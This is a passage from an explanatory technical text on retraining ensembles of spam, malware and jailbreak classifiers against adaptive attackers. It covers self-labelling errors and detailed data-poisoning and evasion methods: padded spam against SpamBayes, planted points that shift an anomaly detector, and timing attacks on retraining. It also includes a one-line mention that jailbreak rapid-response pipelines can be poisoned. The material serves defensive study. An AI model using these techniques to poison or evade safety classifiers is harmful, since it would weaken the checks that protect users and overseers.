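An operator who always retrains the worst filter would now retrain the link filter, which lowers the pool's miss rate to 6.4%. The spammer then targets the header filter, raising the miss rate to 11.8%, and a third update lowers it to 2.8%. So retraining one filter at a time takes three rounds to reach the level that retraining all of them reached in one, as long as no filter forgets what it learned earlier.

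Suppose the spammer sends 1,000 messages in each of the three rounds (the misspellings, the new links and the new headers). If the operator retrains only the worst filter after each round, 694 messages get through in all. Retraining every filter takes three times as much training, and 578 messages get through if the filters' errors are independent, or 1,542 if the filters always fail together. Keeping the filters' errors different therefore helps the operator more than retraining more filters does.

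### Why models fail together

Models that use the same features tend to make the same mistakes, even when their algorithms differ. In *Robust Android Malware Detection System against Adversarial Attacks using Q-Learning*, Rathore, Sahay and colleagues (2021) built eight malware detectors, including a decision tree, a random forest (many decision trees that vote) and a neural network. All eight classified an app by the permissions it requested, such as permission to read text messages.

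The researchers wrote a program that learned by trial and error which permissions to change, up to five per app, to make malware look harmless. One version, which had full knowledge of the detectors and followed a single learned policy, fooled them 44.2% of the time on average. Another didn't know which type of detector it faced but could try several policies learned against different ones, and it averaged 53.2%. Some of that advantage comes from having more tries, but the result suggests that changing the algorithm offers little protection when every detector relies on the same permissions. Chinavle and colleagues' pool of spam-blog classifiers is harder to fool with a single change because each classifier uses a different kind of feature.

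Shared training data may have a similar effect. Chai and colleagues trained five detectors on three kinds of attack, and new examples of those attacks fooled the individual detectors between 13.6% and 18.1% of the time. If the detectors' errors were independent, these attacks would fool a majority vote about 3% of the time, but they fooled the pool 10.6% of the time. For a fourth kind of attack, which was not in the training data, the same calculation gives about 14%, and the attack fooled the pool 13.2% of the time. This is what one would expect if training on the same attacks had left the detectors with the same gaps in what they learned about those attacks. The evidence is weak, though, because the pool averages weighted scores instead of counting votes.

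### Which model is the worst

Operators usually define the worst model as the one with the highest error rate on recent labelled inputs, so the choice depends on which inputs they use. Suppose the word filter misses 60% of the "che4p" campaign and 5% of older spam, while the header filter misses 30% of the campaign and 20% of older spam. The word filter is worse on the campaign alone. But if the campaign makes up a tenth of all spam, the word filter misses 10.5% overall and the header filter 21%. A test on all spam would therefore lead the operator to retrain the header filter, and the word filter would still miss 60% of the campaign.

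A test on unaltered inputs can be just as misleading about which model to retrain. Among the detectors that Rathore and colleagues built, the decision tree had the second-highest accuracy on such inputs, at 91.7%, but it was the easiest to fool, and the attack with several policies succeeded against it 86% of the time. An operator going by accuracy on unaltered inputs would instead have retrained the linear support vector machine, which had the lowest, at 85.4%.

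The ranking can also change with the attack and the measure. In Chai and colleagues' pool of five detectors, XLNet ranked fourth by F1 on the three kinds of attack used in training, but second on the new kind. It had the lowest attack success rate, the share of attacks that succeeded, on both. That rate counts only altered posts, whereas F1 in these tests also includes posts that the detector had got wrong before anyone altered them. XLNet ranked lower by F1 because it made more of these earlier mistakes, even though it resisted alteration well.

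Even with a good test, the worst model isn't always the best one to retrain. A filter's answer affects a three-way vote only when the other two disagree. In the spam example, the word and header filters disagree on 54% of the campaign, so cutting the link filter's miss rate by 20 percentage points would reduce the pool's miss rate by 10.8 points. The link and header filters disagree on 42%, so the same cut to the word filter's miss rate would reduce the pool's by 8.4 points. Retraining the word filter works better in the example only because its miss rate falls by 50 points.

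If the word filter could improve only to 40%, perhaps because the spammer keeps inventing spellings, retraining the link filter to 10% would be better, because the pool would then miss 23.4% instead of 25.8%. An operator who has the resources should train a replacement for each filter, test the pool with one replacement at a time, and deploy the one that helps most. This takes as much training as retraining all three, but it limits how much of the live system changes at once.

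### Retraining one model or replacing the pool

*On the relativity of time* (Guerra-Manzanares and Bahsi, 2022) applies the worst-performer rule to Android malware detection. As Molina-Coronado and colleagues describe it, its detector has a pool of random forests that classify apps by their system calls (requests to the operating system). When the forests disagree, an anomaly detector, which looks for unusual behaviour, classifies the app instead. The system retrains the worst forest and the anomaly detector at fixed intervals, assuming that the true labels are available by then.

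The spam example shows why it makes sense to retrain the anomaly detector as well. The three filters disagree on 75% of the "che4p" campaign, so under this arrangement an anomaly detector would decide those cases. Retraining the word filter would only lower that to 55%. An attacker who can make the forests disagree then only has to fool the anomaly detector.

Karbab and Debbabi (2021), in *Resilient and Adaptive Framework for Large Scale Android Malware Fingerprinting*, replace every model at each update. Their system, PetaDroid, uses several neural networks to classify apps as harmful or harmless from the sequence of Android functions each app calls. During use, it collects apps that the networks collectively classify with high confidence. It periodically adds these apps to the original training data and trains a new set of networks.

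Karbab and Debbabi argue that this works because apps change gradually. Malware authors want their programs to run on as many phones as possible, so they rely on functions that stay the same across Android versions, and new malware resembles the old for some time. PetaDroid's F1 was 98–99% in various tests, but no test involved attackers who responded to a new pool.

The confidence rule keeps out many wrong labels, but it also excludes the apps that the pool classifies with the least confidence, which probably include the newest attacks. Molina-Coronado and colleagues note that discarding such apps may make it harder for a detector to adapt. If every network is replaced at once, and the pool confidently labels a piece of malware as harmless, all the new networks learn the same mistake and no older network is left that might label it differently.

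Rathore and colleagues retrained all eight of their detectors on the altered malware, now correctly labelled, together with older malware and harmless apps. The single-policy attack's average success rate fell from 44.2% to 15.2%, and the several-policy attack's from 53.2% to 29.4%. Ordinary accuracy fell little. The random forest's accuracy went from 93.8% to 93.7% after retraining on the single-policy attack, and to 91.3% after retraining on the several-policy attack.

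This shows that retraining can help many kinds of detector, but not how well a pool of them would have worked, because the experiment tested each one separately. Suppose the eight detectors voted, and malware got through only if it fooled at least five. If each had a 29.4% chance of being fooled, independently of the others, about 5% of the malware would get through. If the same apps fooled every detector, 29.4% would get through. The experiment also covered only one round, and the attacking program apparently didn't learn new policies against the retrained detectors. A program that did would probably have succeeded more often.

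### When the models teach one another

*DroidEvolver* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2019) describes a malware detector that updates only the models that seem out of date. Its five linear models add up weighted evidence from the Android functions an app uses. Each learns by a different algorithm, on the theory that they are unlikely to go out of date at the same time. After the initial training, nobody has to supply labels.

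Alam, Fieblinger and colleagues (2024), in *MORPH*, explain how an update works:

1. The five models score a new app, and the system combines their scores.
2. It excludes any model whose answer departs from the combined one.
3. It retrains the excluded model on that app, using the pool's answer as the correct label.

In initial tests that started from apps dated 2011, DroidEvolver's F1 over the following years averaged 2.19 times that of MaMaDroid, an earlier detector, and was 10.21 times as high in the fifth year.

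Kan, Pendlebury and colleagues (2021) retested DroidEvolver under more realistic conditions in *Investigating Labelless Drift Adaptation for Malware Detection*. According to *ADAPT* (2025), the original tests had used an unrealistic ratio of harmless apps to malware. With that corrected, DroidEvolver's performance dropped suddenly and severely because of *self-poisoning*, in which a classifier's wrong labels lead to updates that produce more wrong labels.

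The three spam filters show how this can happen. For 46.2% of the "che4p" messages, one filter misses the spam and the other two catch it, so the vote corrects the filter that missed it. For another 28.8%, only one filter catches the spam, and the vote trains that filter to let it through. The vote changes nothing for the remaining 25%, where the filters agree, so 38% of all corrections are wrong.

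When all three filters have the same miss rate p and their errors are independent, the share of wrong corrections is simply p:

3p²(1 − p) / [3p²(1 − p) + 3p(1 − p)²] = p

At a miss rate of 20%, four in five corrections are right and the pool probably improves. At 60%, most corrections are wrong, and each wrong one makes the next vote less reliable. A pool that has kept up with gradual change can therefore deteriorate quickly after one attack that most of its members miss.

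Kan and colleagues built an improved version, DroidEvolver++, but according to *ADAPT* it still deteriorated quickly when it relied only on its own labels. When Alam and colleagues ran it on Android apps from 2019 to 2021, its F1 was 2.65% lower with updates to the pool than without them.

Its F1 averaged only 23.3%, so most of its trouble had another cause. Alam and colleagues found that the linear models did badly as the apps changed, which suggests that the models went out of date together despite their different algorithms. MORPH, which also learns from its own labels, averaged 53.8%. But it uses a neural network and keeps training on the original, correctly labelled apps, so it's unclear how much of the gap came from the choice of which models to update.

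A human check would prevent the wrong corrections, but it takes a lot of work. If each of the three spam filters independently flags 1% of legitimate mail by mistake, they disagree on about 3,000 of every 100,000 legitimate messages. Staff could label a sample of the disputed messages and retrain only on that. They would still never review the 5.4% of the campaign that all three filters miss, because the filters agree on those messages. Using disagreement as a trigger for retraining has the same weakness.

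### Changing only the weights

Reweighting is the quickest policy because it requires no training, and it is easy to undo. However, it can't help the pool catch attacks that every model in it misses, and in the three-filter example it reduced the miss rate only from 34.2% to 30%.

That example gave each filter the same weight for every message, but Chai and colleagues vary the weights from one post to the next. A language model first rewrites the post several times without changing its meaning, and each of the five detectors scores every version. A small neural network then sets the weight of each score. It starts with the rules that a detector is less reliable if its scores vary a lot between versions, and that a version is less reliable if the detectors disagree about it. Training on labelled examples refines these rules.

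Varying the weights in this way lowered the attack success rate from 11.8% with fixed weights to 10.6% on the kinds of attack used in training, and from 14.8% to 13.2% on the new kind. Always trusting the most confident detector did worse than either, with rates of 12.1% and 16.5%. An altered input can make a detector both wrong and highly confident, so under this rule an attacker who fools one detector thoroughly enough can control the outcome.

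Chai and colleagues also measured how much of the improvement in accuracy under attack came from training the detectors and how much from training the weights.

| Trained on attacks | Kinds of attack used in training | New kind of attack |
|---|---|---|
| Neither detectors nor weights | 81.7% | 79.3% |
| Detectors only | 84.2% | 82.5% |
| Detectors and weights | 85.6% | 82.9% |

Most of the gain came from training the detectors. Training the weights as well added 1.4 percentage points on familiar attacks and 0.4 on the new kind, which is small enough to be chance. The researchers trained the detectors and the weights in turn on separate examples. If they had used the same examples for both, training would have given the most weight to whichever detector had memorised them best.

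In another experiment they updated only the weights and left the detectors unchanged, which worked less well than updating both. They advise operators to update the detectors if the attacks are serious enough, and otherwise to save money by changing only the weights. All these tests used a fixed set of attack methods, so they don't show how long new weights would stay effective before attackers found a way round them.

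Dasgupta, Collins and McCarrick (2020), in *Playing to Learn Better*, take the idea further by choosing one classifier for each query. They train several classifiers in advance, each against attacks of a different strength, and leave them unchanged. The stronger classifiers use more resources. The system can't directly detect whether a query has been altered, so it plays a simulated game against a model of the attacker to estimate how common each strength of attack is. It then chooses the classifier with the best balance of expected accuracy and resource use.

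Suppose a correct answer is worth 10 units. A cheap classifier gets 95% of ordinary messages right but only 55% of altered ones, while a stronger one gets 95% of both right and costs one unit more per message. The stronger classifier's extra accuracy is worth an average of 4 units per altered message, so it is worth using when more than a quarter of messages are altered. In Dasgupta and colleagues' tests on text, the system learned the mix of attacks and reduced costs without losing accuracy. An attack unlike any used to train the classifiers would still require retraining.

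### Choosing without a direct comparison

None of these experiments compares retraining all the models with retraining only the worst when the attacker adapts to each update. The closest comparison is the spam-blog experiment by Chinavle and colleagues, in which retraining one classifier at a time was almost as accurate as retraining all five and took about a tenth as many retrainings. That favours selective updates when spam changes for reasons unrelated to the updates, but the spammers in that test weren't looking for the classifiers left unchanged.

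Against an attacker who does look for them, the three-filter example supports retraining all three, provided the training data are good and the filters keep making different mistakes. If the data are bad, retraining only one filter limits the damage. Suppose each filter independently flags 1% of legitimate mail by mistake. The pool then blocks about 30 of every 100,000 legitimate messages. If a hasty update on bad examples raises the word filter's rate to 5%, the pool blocks about 109. If the same examples raise all three rates to 5%, the pool blocks 725 when the filters' errors are independent and 5,000 when they flag the same messages.

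Given these figures, the choice of policy should probably depend on the quality of the reports. With only a few unchecked reports, the operator could change the weights, or retrain one filter and rely on the others to outvote its mistakes. Once staff have checked the labels and collected varied examples, retraining all the filters makes more sense. Giving each filter a partly different set of reports may help keep their errors independent, but each filter then learns from fewer examples of the new attack.

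## Wrong labels and attacks on the retraining itself

Bad training data comes from honest mistakes and from attackers. A user may report a newsletter as spam, or the filter may label a new spam message as harmless and then train on that label. Attackers plant messages to make the next version of the filter worse. These messages can do damage even when their labels are correct. A spammer can send real spam that contains ordinary words, and when users report it, the filter learns to associate those words with spam. Checking labels therefore removes honest mistakes but can let planted messages through.

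### How a wrong label grows

Graham's filter gave the "che4p" message a score of 0.61, below the 0.9 needed to block it. If the filter labelled its own training data, it would label the message as legitimate mail. After five such messages, the spam probability of "che4p" would drop from 0.4 to the minimum of 0.01, and the same message would score 0.02, so retraining would reinforce the original mistake.

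The mistake can also spread to similar messages. Suppose each wrong label in one round leads to *g* wrong labels in the next, so that 20 wrong labels become 20*g*ᵏ after *k* updates. After five updates, there are about 150 if *g* is 1.5 and fewer than one if *g* is 0.5. Correctly labelled examples of similar messages keep *g* down. Presumably *g* was below 1 in the jailbreak experiment where weekly self-labelling worked, and above 1 when DroidEvolver poisoned itself.

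*ADAPT* draws on a theorem by Kumar, Ma and Liang about data that changes gradually. It limits the loss (here a measure of error between 0 and 1) after T rounds of self-labelling to

β^(T+1) × (initial loss + a term that shrinks with more data)

where β is at least 2 and rises with the amount of change per round. The limit therefore at least doubles with every update. Even without the second term, an initial loss of 0.01 gives a limit of 0.64 after five updates, and after six the limit exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. Real errors may grow much more slowly, but a few good months of self-labelling are no assurance about the following year.

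### Confidence thresholds that differ by class

The usual precaution, which PetaDroid also uses, is to train only on labels the classifier is confident about. With a threshold of 0.95, the filter would not mislabel the "che4p" message that scored 0.61, but it would also learn nothing from it. The rule also fails when the classifier is confidently wrong. If a spam message scores 0.02, that counts as 98% confidence that it is legitimate, so the filter trains on the wrong label.

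The malware detector in *ADAPT* retrains every month on its own labels, with separate thresholds for malware and harmless files. Each month it adjusts both:

new threshold = λ × average confidence this month + (1 − λ) × base threshold

The average covers only the files the detector has assigned to that class. If the base threshold for malware is 0.70 and λ is 0.25, an average confidence of 0.90 gives a threshold of 0.75. If malware changes and the average falls to 0.74, the threshold drops to 0.71, so more of the unfamiliar malware gets into training.

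On APIGraph, a collection of Android apps, the best base thresholds were 0.96 to 0.98 for harmless apps and 0.63 to 0.70 for malware. The difference makes sense because malware authors try to make their apps look harmless, and nobody does the reverse. Using the high threshold for both classes kept the changed malware out of the training set. As a result, over the first six months a random forest missed 31.2% of malware instead of 26.6%, and a neural network missed 25.1% instead of 21.4%. The high threshold also lowered false positives slightly.

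Two further steps make the labels more reliable. The system creates extra examples by swapping some features between files of the same class, and keeps an example only if the current model still gives it the same label. It also trains on blends of two files, with their labels blended in the same proportions, which makes the model less overconfident.

The table gives average F1 scores for the learning algorithm that did best with this method on each dataset.

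| Dataset | Never updated | Retrained on own labels | Retrained on correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin (Android) | 44.9 | 57.1 | 68.3 |
| APIGraph (Android) | 57.0 | 76.8 | 89.0 |
| BODMAS (Windows) | 99.2 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| EMBER (Windows) | 92.3 | 93.5 | 93.1 |
| PDF files | 98.0 | 99.1 | 98.8 |

The models with correct labels didn't get the extra or blended examples, which probably explains why they did slightly worse on the last two datasets. Self-labelling helped most on the Android data, where malware changed most, but it gave only about half to two thirds of the improvement that correct labels would have given. On Drebin the updated detector still missed 56.6% of malware.

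The low malware threshold also caused more harmless apps to enter the training data with malware labels, especially after four years. With boosted decision trees on APIGraph, the false positive rate rose from 0.97% to 2.26%.

Much of the stability came from the original, correctly labelled data, which the system includes in every update. Without that data, the boosted trees at first did slightly better on APIGraph than a version that was never updated. Over a longer period they did worse, with an average F1 of 61.2 compared with 66.5.

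### A new labelling model every month

To stop errors accumulating, *LFreeDA* (Li and Bertino, 2025) trains a new labelling model from scratch each month, using the original labelled files and the latest unlabelled ones. A wrong label in July can't affect the labels for August, because the August model isn't trained on July's labels.

The labelling model takes each Windows program as a small greyscale image made from its bytes. One part of the network learns to tell old files from new ones, and training adjusts the rest so that it can't. This leaves features that old and new files share, so what the network learned from the old labels should also apply to the new files. The network is also trained to reconstruct each image, which discourages it from discarding details that matter only in the new files.

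The system then keeps a label only if the model is at least 95% confident in it and the file isn't an outlier among files with the same label. It trains the final classifier on the original files and the files that pass, this time using a map of the possible paths through each program.

Li and Bertino tested five monthly updates on malware from 2024. Between 27% and 50% of each month's malware families were absent the month before. The filter kept 61% of the files and raised label accuracy from 79.8% to 88.2%. That accuracy ranged from 86.1% to 90.1% across the months with no downward trend, which is consistent with errors not accumulating, though five updates is a short test. The final classifier was 82% accurate, about 8 to 13 percentage points better than models that were never updated and 3 to 4 points worse than models retrained on correct labels.

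On average, about 202 of every 1,000 files had wrong labels before filtering. The filter kept 610 files, of which 72 were mislabelled, and discarded the other 390, of which 130 were mislabelled. The labelling model had therefore misjudged a third of the discarded files. Removing them protected the final classifier from those errors, but also kept it from learning from those files, which probably included much of the least familiar malware.

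The method needs a lot of data as well. In a separate test on sorting malware into families, labelling improved noticeably for classes with at least 244 unlabelled files. Several families had fewer than 60, and the final classifier was only 52.9% accurate. The method also assumes that no new classes appear. It suits monthly maintenance better than responding to a new attack.

### Planted messages

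Neither of these methods was designed for attackers who plant data. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues demonstrated the danger as early as 2008 in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, where they attacked SpamBayes, a popular filter based partly on Graham's ideas. They assumed that an organisation retrained the filter periodically, for example every week, on all the mail it received. They planted spam padded with words that occur in legitimate mail. After training on these messages as spam, the filter began to block legitimate messages containing those words.

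Planted messages making up 1% of a 10,000-message training set made the filter useless to most people. Graham's formula helps explain how so few messages can have this effect. Suppose the training set has 5,000 messages of each kind, and "brochure" occurs 20 times in legitimate mail and once in spam. Its spam probability is 0.02. If 101 planted messages each use it once, the probability rises to 0.71. Legitimate mail contains many words this rare, and one long planted message can include thousands of them.

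Nelson and colleagues also tried a narrower attack that blocks a particular email. A dishonest contractor, for example, might use it to stop a customer receiving rivals' bids. An attacker who knew enough about the email's wording could keep it out of the inbox 90% of the time. This attack is harder to notice because the filter still works normally on other mail.

*Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) found that the newer rapid-response pipeline for jailbreaks is also vulnerable to poisoning.

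### How far planted data can move a detector

An operator can sometimes calculate how much damage planted data could do. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, did so for a detector that stores the average position of examples of normal web traffic. The detector accepts any request within a fixed distance of that average and updates the average with each request it accepts. An attacker can send unusual requests that still fall within that distance, moving the average towards a harmful request until the detector accepts that too.

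How quickly this works depends on what the detector does with old data. If it keeps everything, each new point counts for less as the total grows. After *i* planted points, the average has moved by at most

ln(1 + i/n)

radii. If the detector drops an old point for every new one, the total stays at *n*, and the last planted point has as much influence as the first. The average then moves by

i/n

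radii. For a detector that starts with 1,000 points, an attacker needs at least this many planted points:

| Distance to move the average | All points kept | Old points dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 radii | 197 | 180 |
| 1 radius | 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 5 radii | 147,413 | 5,000 |

The second formula holds on average if the detector drops points at random, and dropping the oldest is no safer. Kloft and Laskov also tried dropping the stored point most similar to the new one, which preserves variety, but the average still moved in proportion to the number of planted points. On real web traffic, the attacker never had to send more points than 35% of the number the detector started with.

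Keeping all the data is a strong defence only against attacks that need to move the average a long way. The 20 kinds of attack in the experiments lay 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the boundary, where the two rules hardly differ. A detector that never drops data also adapts more and more slowly to legitimate changes.

Limiting the attacker's share of the data works much better. Let ν be the planted share of incoming points, and D the distance the average has moved, in radii. A planted point pushes the average forward by 1/n, while a normal point pulls it back by D/n on average. The two effects balance when ν = (1 − ν)D, so the expected distance never exceeds

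ν / (1 − ν)

however long the attack lasts. At 5% of the data, the attacker can move the average by 0.053 radii, and at 15% by 0.176. The 20 attacks would have needed between 5.5% and 15.2%. In a simulation of one that needed 15.2% according to the formula, the attack failed with 14% and succeeded with 16%.

This bound assumes that the detector goes on accepting all normal traffic. If the boundary moves far enough to exclude some of it, fewer normal points pull the average back. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a limit α on the false positive rate. If the rate exceeds α, the operator restores a safe version and pauses updates. The bound becomes

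(ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α))

With ν at 5% and α at 0.5%, that is 0.058 radii, only slightly more than before.

An attacker's influence depends on their share of the training data, which can be much larger than their share of traffic. In the earlier spam example, 200 attack messages a day were 0.2% of all mail but supplied 20 of the 70 daily reports in the buffer, or 29%. The formulas don't apply directly to a spam filter, but an operator who trains mainly on suspicious messages gives attackers much more influence than one who adds a large sample of ordinary mail.

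### Attacks on the trigger

An attacker can also trigger retraining when there is nothing to learn. Kloft and Laskov mention junk traffic designed to cause so many false alarms that the operator switches the detector off. Similarly, false reports can cause needless retraining if the trigger is a count. If the operator enforces a minimum interval between updates, an update triggered by a false alarm can also delay the response to a real attack.

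The opposite tactic is to stay below the threshold. Suppose a filter normally gets 1% of 100,000 daily messages wrong and retrains when the rate exceeds 3%. A spammer could get almost 2,000 extra messages through every day without triggering retraining. Retraining at least once a month regardless of the error rate would limit how long this could last, though some updates would be unnecessary. Planted data can be even less conspicuous, because the detector accepts the points in Kloft and Laskov's attack as normal.

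Attackers may also work out when retraining takes place. Sagduyu, Shi and Erpek (2019), in *Adversarial Deep Learning for Over-the-Air Spectrum Poisoning Attacks*, simulated a radio transmitter that uses a neural network to predict when a channel is free and retrains it on new measurements of the channel. An attacker who had determined when this retraining started and ended interfered only with those measurements, so anyone monitoring the data transmissions would have found no jamming. The transmitter's throughput fell from 98.96% of the ideal to 87.27%, and the loss continued after the interference stopped.

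### Checks before an update goes live

Most defences against bad data slow the response. The times below are for the spam filter, assuming that staff can label 100 messages a day and a normal update takes two days.

| Countermeasure | Weakness it addresses | Added response time |
|---|---|---|
| Human review | Wrong labels and false reports | Half a day for 50 messages |
| Limit on each source | Planted data and forced updates | Time for enough separate people to report the attack |
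| Trusted test set | Updates that do measurable harm | One to two hours, if testing takes as long as at Anthropic |
| Holding new data for a day | Planted data that takes time to show up | One day |
| Random start time | Attackers who infer the schedule | One day on average, if the wait is up to two days |
| Rollback | Harm discovered after deployment | None beforehand, but about two days to replace the withdrawn update |

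Human review works best on the inputs the classifier is least sure about. In *ADAPT*, boosted trees on the Drebin apps scored an F1 of 57.1 with their own labels. With 50 correct labels a month for randomly chosen apps, and no self-labelling, they scored 62.5. Using the same 50 labels on the least certain apps raised this to 81.3, and adding self-labelling raised it only to 81.7. So the uncertain prompts that harmed the jailbreak detector when it labelled them itself are probably the most useful ones for a person to label. Reviewers should also check a few confident labels, or they will never see the errors the classifier is sure about.

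A limit on how much each source can contribute to the training data needs the right unit. In the SpamBayes experiments, planted messages made up 2% of the training set but contained more than six times as many words as all the original messages. Limiting how much one message can contribute would therefore have helped more than limiting the number of messages. Limits per account are useful only if accounts are hard to obtain, because an attacker with four accounts gets four times the allowance. They also delay real fixes, because if no account may supply more than 5% of a 100-report buffer, at least 20 accounts have to report a new campaign before retraining starts.

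A trusted test set consists of inputs that staff have labelled and that attackers can't add to. Nelson and colleagues used one in a defence called Reject On Negative Impact, which measures how training on each message changes the filter's accuracy and discards messages that lower it a lot. The defence greatly reduced the damage from messages padded with ordinary words. Testing messages individually is practical for a filter that trains in seconds. If each training run took half an hour, as it does for Anthropic's classifiers, testing 1,000 messages this way would take about three weeks, so the operator would have to test them in batches.

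As with Anthropic's biology questions, the overall false positive rate can hide harm to one group. The test set therefore needs enough of the mail an attacker might want to block, such as rivals' bids, and staff have to check the false positive rate on that mail separately.

Kloft and Laskov suggest holding new data for a period such as 24 hours before training on it, so that there is enough to estimate the false positive rate reliably. Staff can review labels during the same period, so the review need not add any delay.

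Random start times make retraining harder to predict, but an attacker with a test mailbox can still notice when the filter's behaviour changes. Sagduyu and colleagues had their transmitter deliberately make a few wrong decisions, so that an attacker observing it learned a false picture of its behaviour. This raised throughput from 3.13% to 76.04% of the ideal, but against an attack on the network in normal use rather than during retraining. A spam filter could hide its behaviour in the same way only by deliberately misclassifying some messages, which would be hard to justify to users whose mail it blocked.

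Rollback limits the damage from anything the other checks miss. But it also removes what the filter has learned since the older version, so "che4p" may get through again until a clean update is ready, and a spammer who rotates tricks could exploit every gap in the older version. Attackers might provoke rollbacks for this reason. Operators can reduce the loss by recording the source and date of each training example, so they can delete the suspect ones and retrain on the rest. With self-labelling, they also need to keep several old versions, because errors may build up for months before anyone notices.

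## Why alternating updates may never settle

A spam filter trained only on last week's spam may alternate between blocking the word "cheap" and blocking the word spammers use instead. But retrained filters also change for other reasons, so an operator can't tell from weekly changes alone that the filter is alternating between the same rules.

### Recognising oscillation

*Oscillation* means that a classifier keeps returning to earlier states, or keeps swinging around a stable point, instead of settling. A stable point is a classifier that does not change when retrained on the inputs it provokes. In *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) formalize returning by calling a state *recurrent* if the system comes arbitrarily close to it infinitely often. A classifier that never changes also fits this definition, so an oscillating one must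 keep moving more than some fixed distance away between returns.

To apply this to a real filter, the operator needs a distance between versions and a tolerance. The distance can be the share of messages in a fixed stored set that two versions classify differently. The set should include old attacks, or versions that differ only in which attacks they catch will look identical. To set the tolerance, the operator can train several copies on the same data with different random starting points. If the copies disagree on 1% of the messages, a 1% difference between rounds could come from the random starting points alone.

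These invented figures show what four patterns would look like, given that tolerance:

| Pattern | Versions 1 and 2 | Versions 2 and 3 | Versions 3 and 4 | Versions 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random variation between trainings | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Oscillation | 12% | 12% | 12% | 1% |
| Escalation | 12% | 12% | 12% | 20% |
| Slow convergence | 12% | 8% | 5% | 18% |

In escalation both sides keep improving, so the filter keeps moving away from where it began. To distinguish escalation from oscillation, the operator can test every version of the filter against the attacks from every round. In escalation, the newest version should stop all the earlier attacks, and the newest attack should get past all the earlier versions. In oscillation, the newest version lets through an attack that an earlier version stopped.

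This second test matters because a long cycle looks like escalation until it repeats. If a spammer rotates five spellings, the first four or five versions of the filter all differ from one another. Replaying the first spelling against the third version would give an earlier warning. The operator also has to rule out causes other than attackers, since a filter retrained on shop advertising each November may return to much the same state every year.

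### A game in which the weights flip

Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, prove that alternating updates can fail to settle even for a very simple linear classifier. The classifier multiplies each feature of an input by a weight, adds up the results, and chooses the class by whether the total is positive or negative. In a spam filter, a positive total means spam. Each feature averages μ in spam and −μ in legitimate mail, and the features are independent within each class.

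The attacker may shift every feature of every message by up to ε. The defender chooses the weights that minimise

average of max(0, 1 − y × score) + (λ/2) × sum of squared weights

where y is 1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail, and λ controls how strongly training discourages large weights. The two sides take turns, and each plays its *best response*, the move that does best against the opponent's latest move.

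Suppose a measure of sales language averages 0.5 in spam and −0.5 in legitimate mail, and ε is 1.

1. The filter gives the feature a positive weight, since more sales language suggests spam.
2. The attacker lowers the feature by 1 in spam and raises it by 1 in legitimate mail. Its average in spam is now −0.5.
3. In the altered data, less sales language suggests spam, so retraining makes the weight negative.
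4. The attacker goes back to the original messages and shifts them the other way. The average in spam is now 1.5.
5. Retraining makes the weight positive again, and the cycle starts over.

If a feature averages 2 in spam, however, an attacker facing a positive weight can lower that average only to 1, which still suggests spam, so the weight stays positive. Balcan and colleagues call a feature *robust* if its average is further from zero than ε, and *non-robust* otherwise. They prove that if a non-robust feature has a positive weight in one round, its weight in the next is negative or zero, and that a negative weight likewise becomes positive or zero.

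The flipping can do real damage. Suppose a filter has one feature that averages 2 and two that average 0.5, and every message matches the average for its class. If λ is 6, the best weights are the training spam's averages divided by 6.

| Version | Averages in training spam | Weights | Score of unaltered spam | Score of spam altered to beat this version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.33, 0.08, 0.08 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
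| 2 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 0.17, −0.08, −0.08 | 0.25 | −0.08 |
| 3 | 1, 1.5, 1.5 | 0.17, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.58 | −0.08 |
| 4 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 0.17, −0.08, −0.08 | 0.25 | −0.08 |

From here on, the filter alternates between versions 2 and 3. Both classify all unaltered mail correctly but misclassify every altered message. Version 1, which had never trained on an attack, would have classified all the altered messages correctly.

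### When the theorem applies

Flipping alone doesn't rule out convergence, because the flipping weights might shrink towards zero. Balcan and colleagues therefore add conditions that keep them large. Their data has one strong feature that gives the right answer with probability p, and many weak ones whose averages are above zero but less than half of ε. The theorem says that the weights never converge if the variances are bounded and both λ and the number of weak features are large enough. A sufficient condition is

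p < 1 − ½(σ/M + λ/(2M²)) − ½σ√(2/λ)

where σ is at least 1 and no feature has a larger standard deviation, and M is the square root of the sum of the squared averages of the weak features.

With 10,000 weak features that each average 0.1, M is 10. If σ is 1 and λ is 20, the theorem applies whenever the strong feature is right less than about 74% of the time. With only 100 such features, M is 1 and the condition can't hold for any λ. The formula also limits how large a "large enough" λ can be, since λ must stay small compared with M².

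The proof shows that consecutive versions always differ by at least a fixed amount. With each update, the weights on the weak features change sign or go to zero, so the new version differs from the last by at least the size of those weights. Under the condition above, those weights always make up at least a fixed share of the total weight, and the total can't shrink to zero, so the difference can't either.

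This proves that the weights don't settle, but oscillation also requires them to return to earlier values. They do, because the attacker's shift depends only on whether each weight is positive, negative or zero, and each shift leads to exactly one best classifier. With n features there are at most 3ⁿ combinations of signs, so one must eventually recur, and the sequence repeats from then on. The argument assumes exact training on the same original messages every round.

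Balcan and colleagues also trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten zeros from ones. With alternating updates, the change in the weights from one round to the next kept fluctuating around 0.3, almost three times the change under a training method that anticipates the attack. The comparison suggests that random variation in training wasn't the main cause of these changes. They measured only the distance between consecutive versions, so the results don't show whether the classifier returned to earlier states.

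### The equilibrium that retraining misses

A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of moves where neither side can gain by changing only its own move. This game always has at least one. The attacker's move can differ between equilibria, but the classifier is always the same and gives zero weight to every non-robust feature.

In the three-feature example, the attacker shifts the weak features by 0.5 instead of the full 1, which brings their averages to zero in both classes. They now carry no information, so the filter gives them zero weight, which means the attacker gains nothing by shifting them differently. The filter's weights are 0.17, 0 and 0, and altered spam scores 0.17, so the filter catches all of it.

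Alternating updates don't find this equilibrium, because as long as a weak feature has a positive weight, the attacker does best by shifting it the full distance. Even a filter that starts at the equilibrium can move away from it. Balcan and colleagues assume that during alternating training the attacker doesn't change features with zero weight. The weak features then average 0.5 in spam again, retraining gives them positive weights, and the flipping starts.

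### How deployed systems differ from the model

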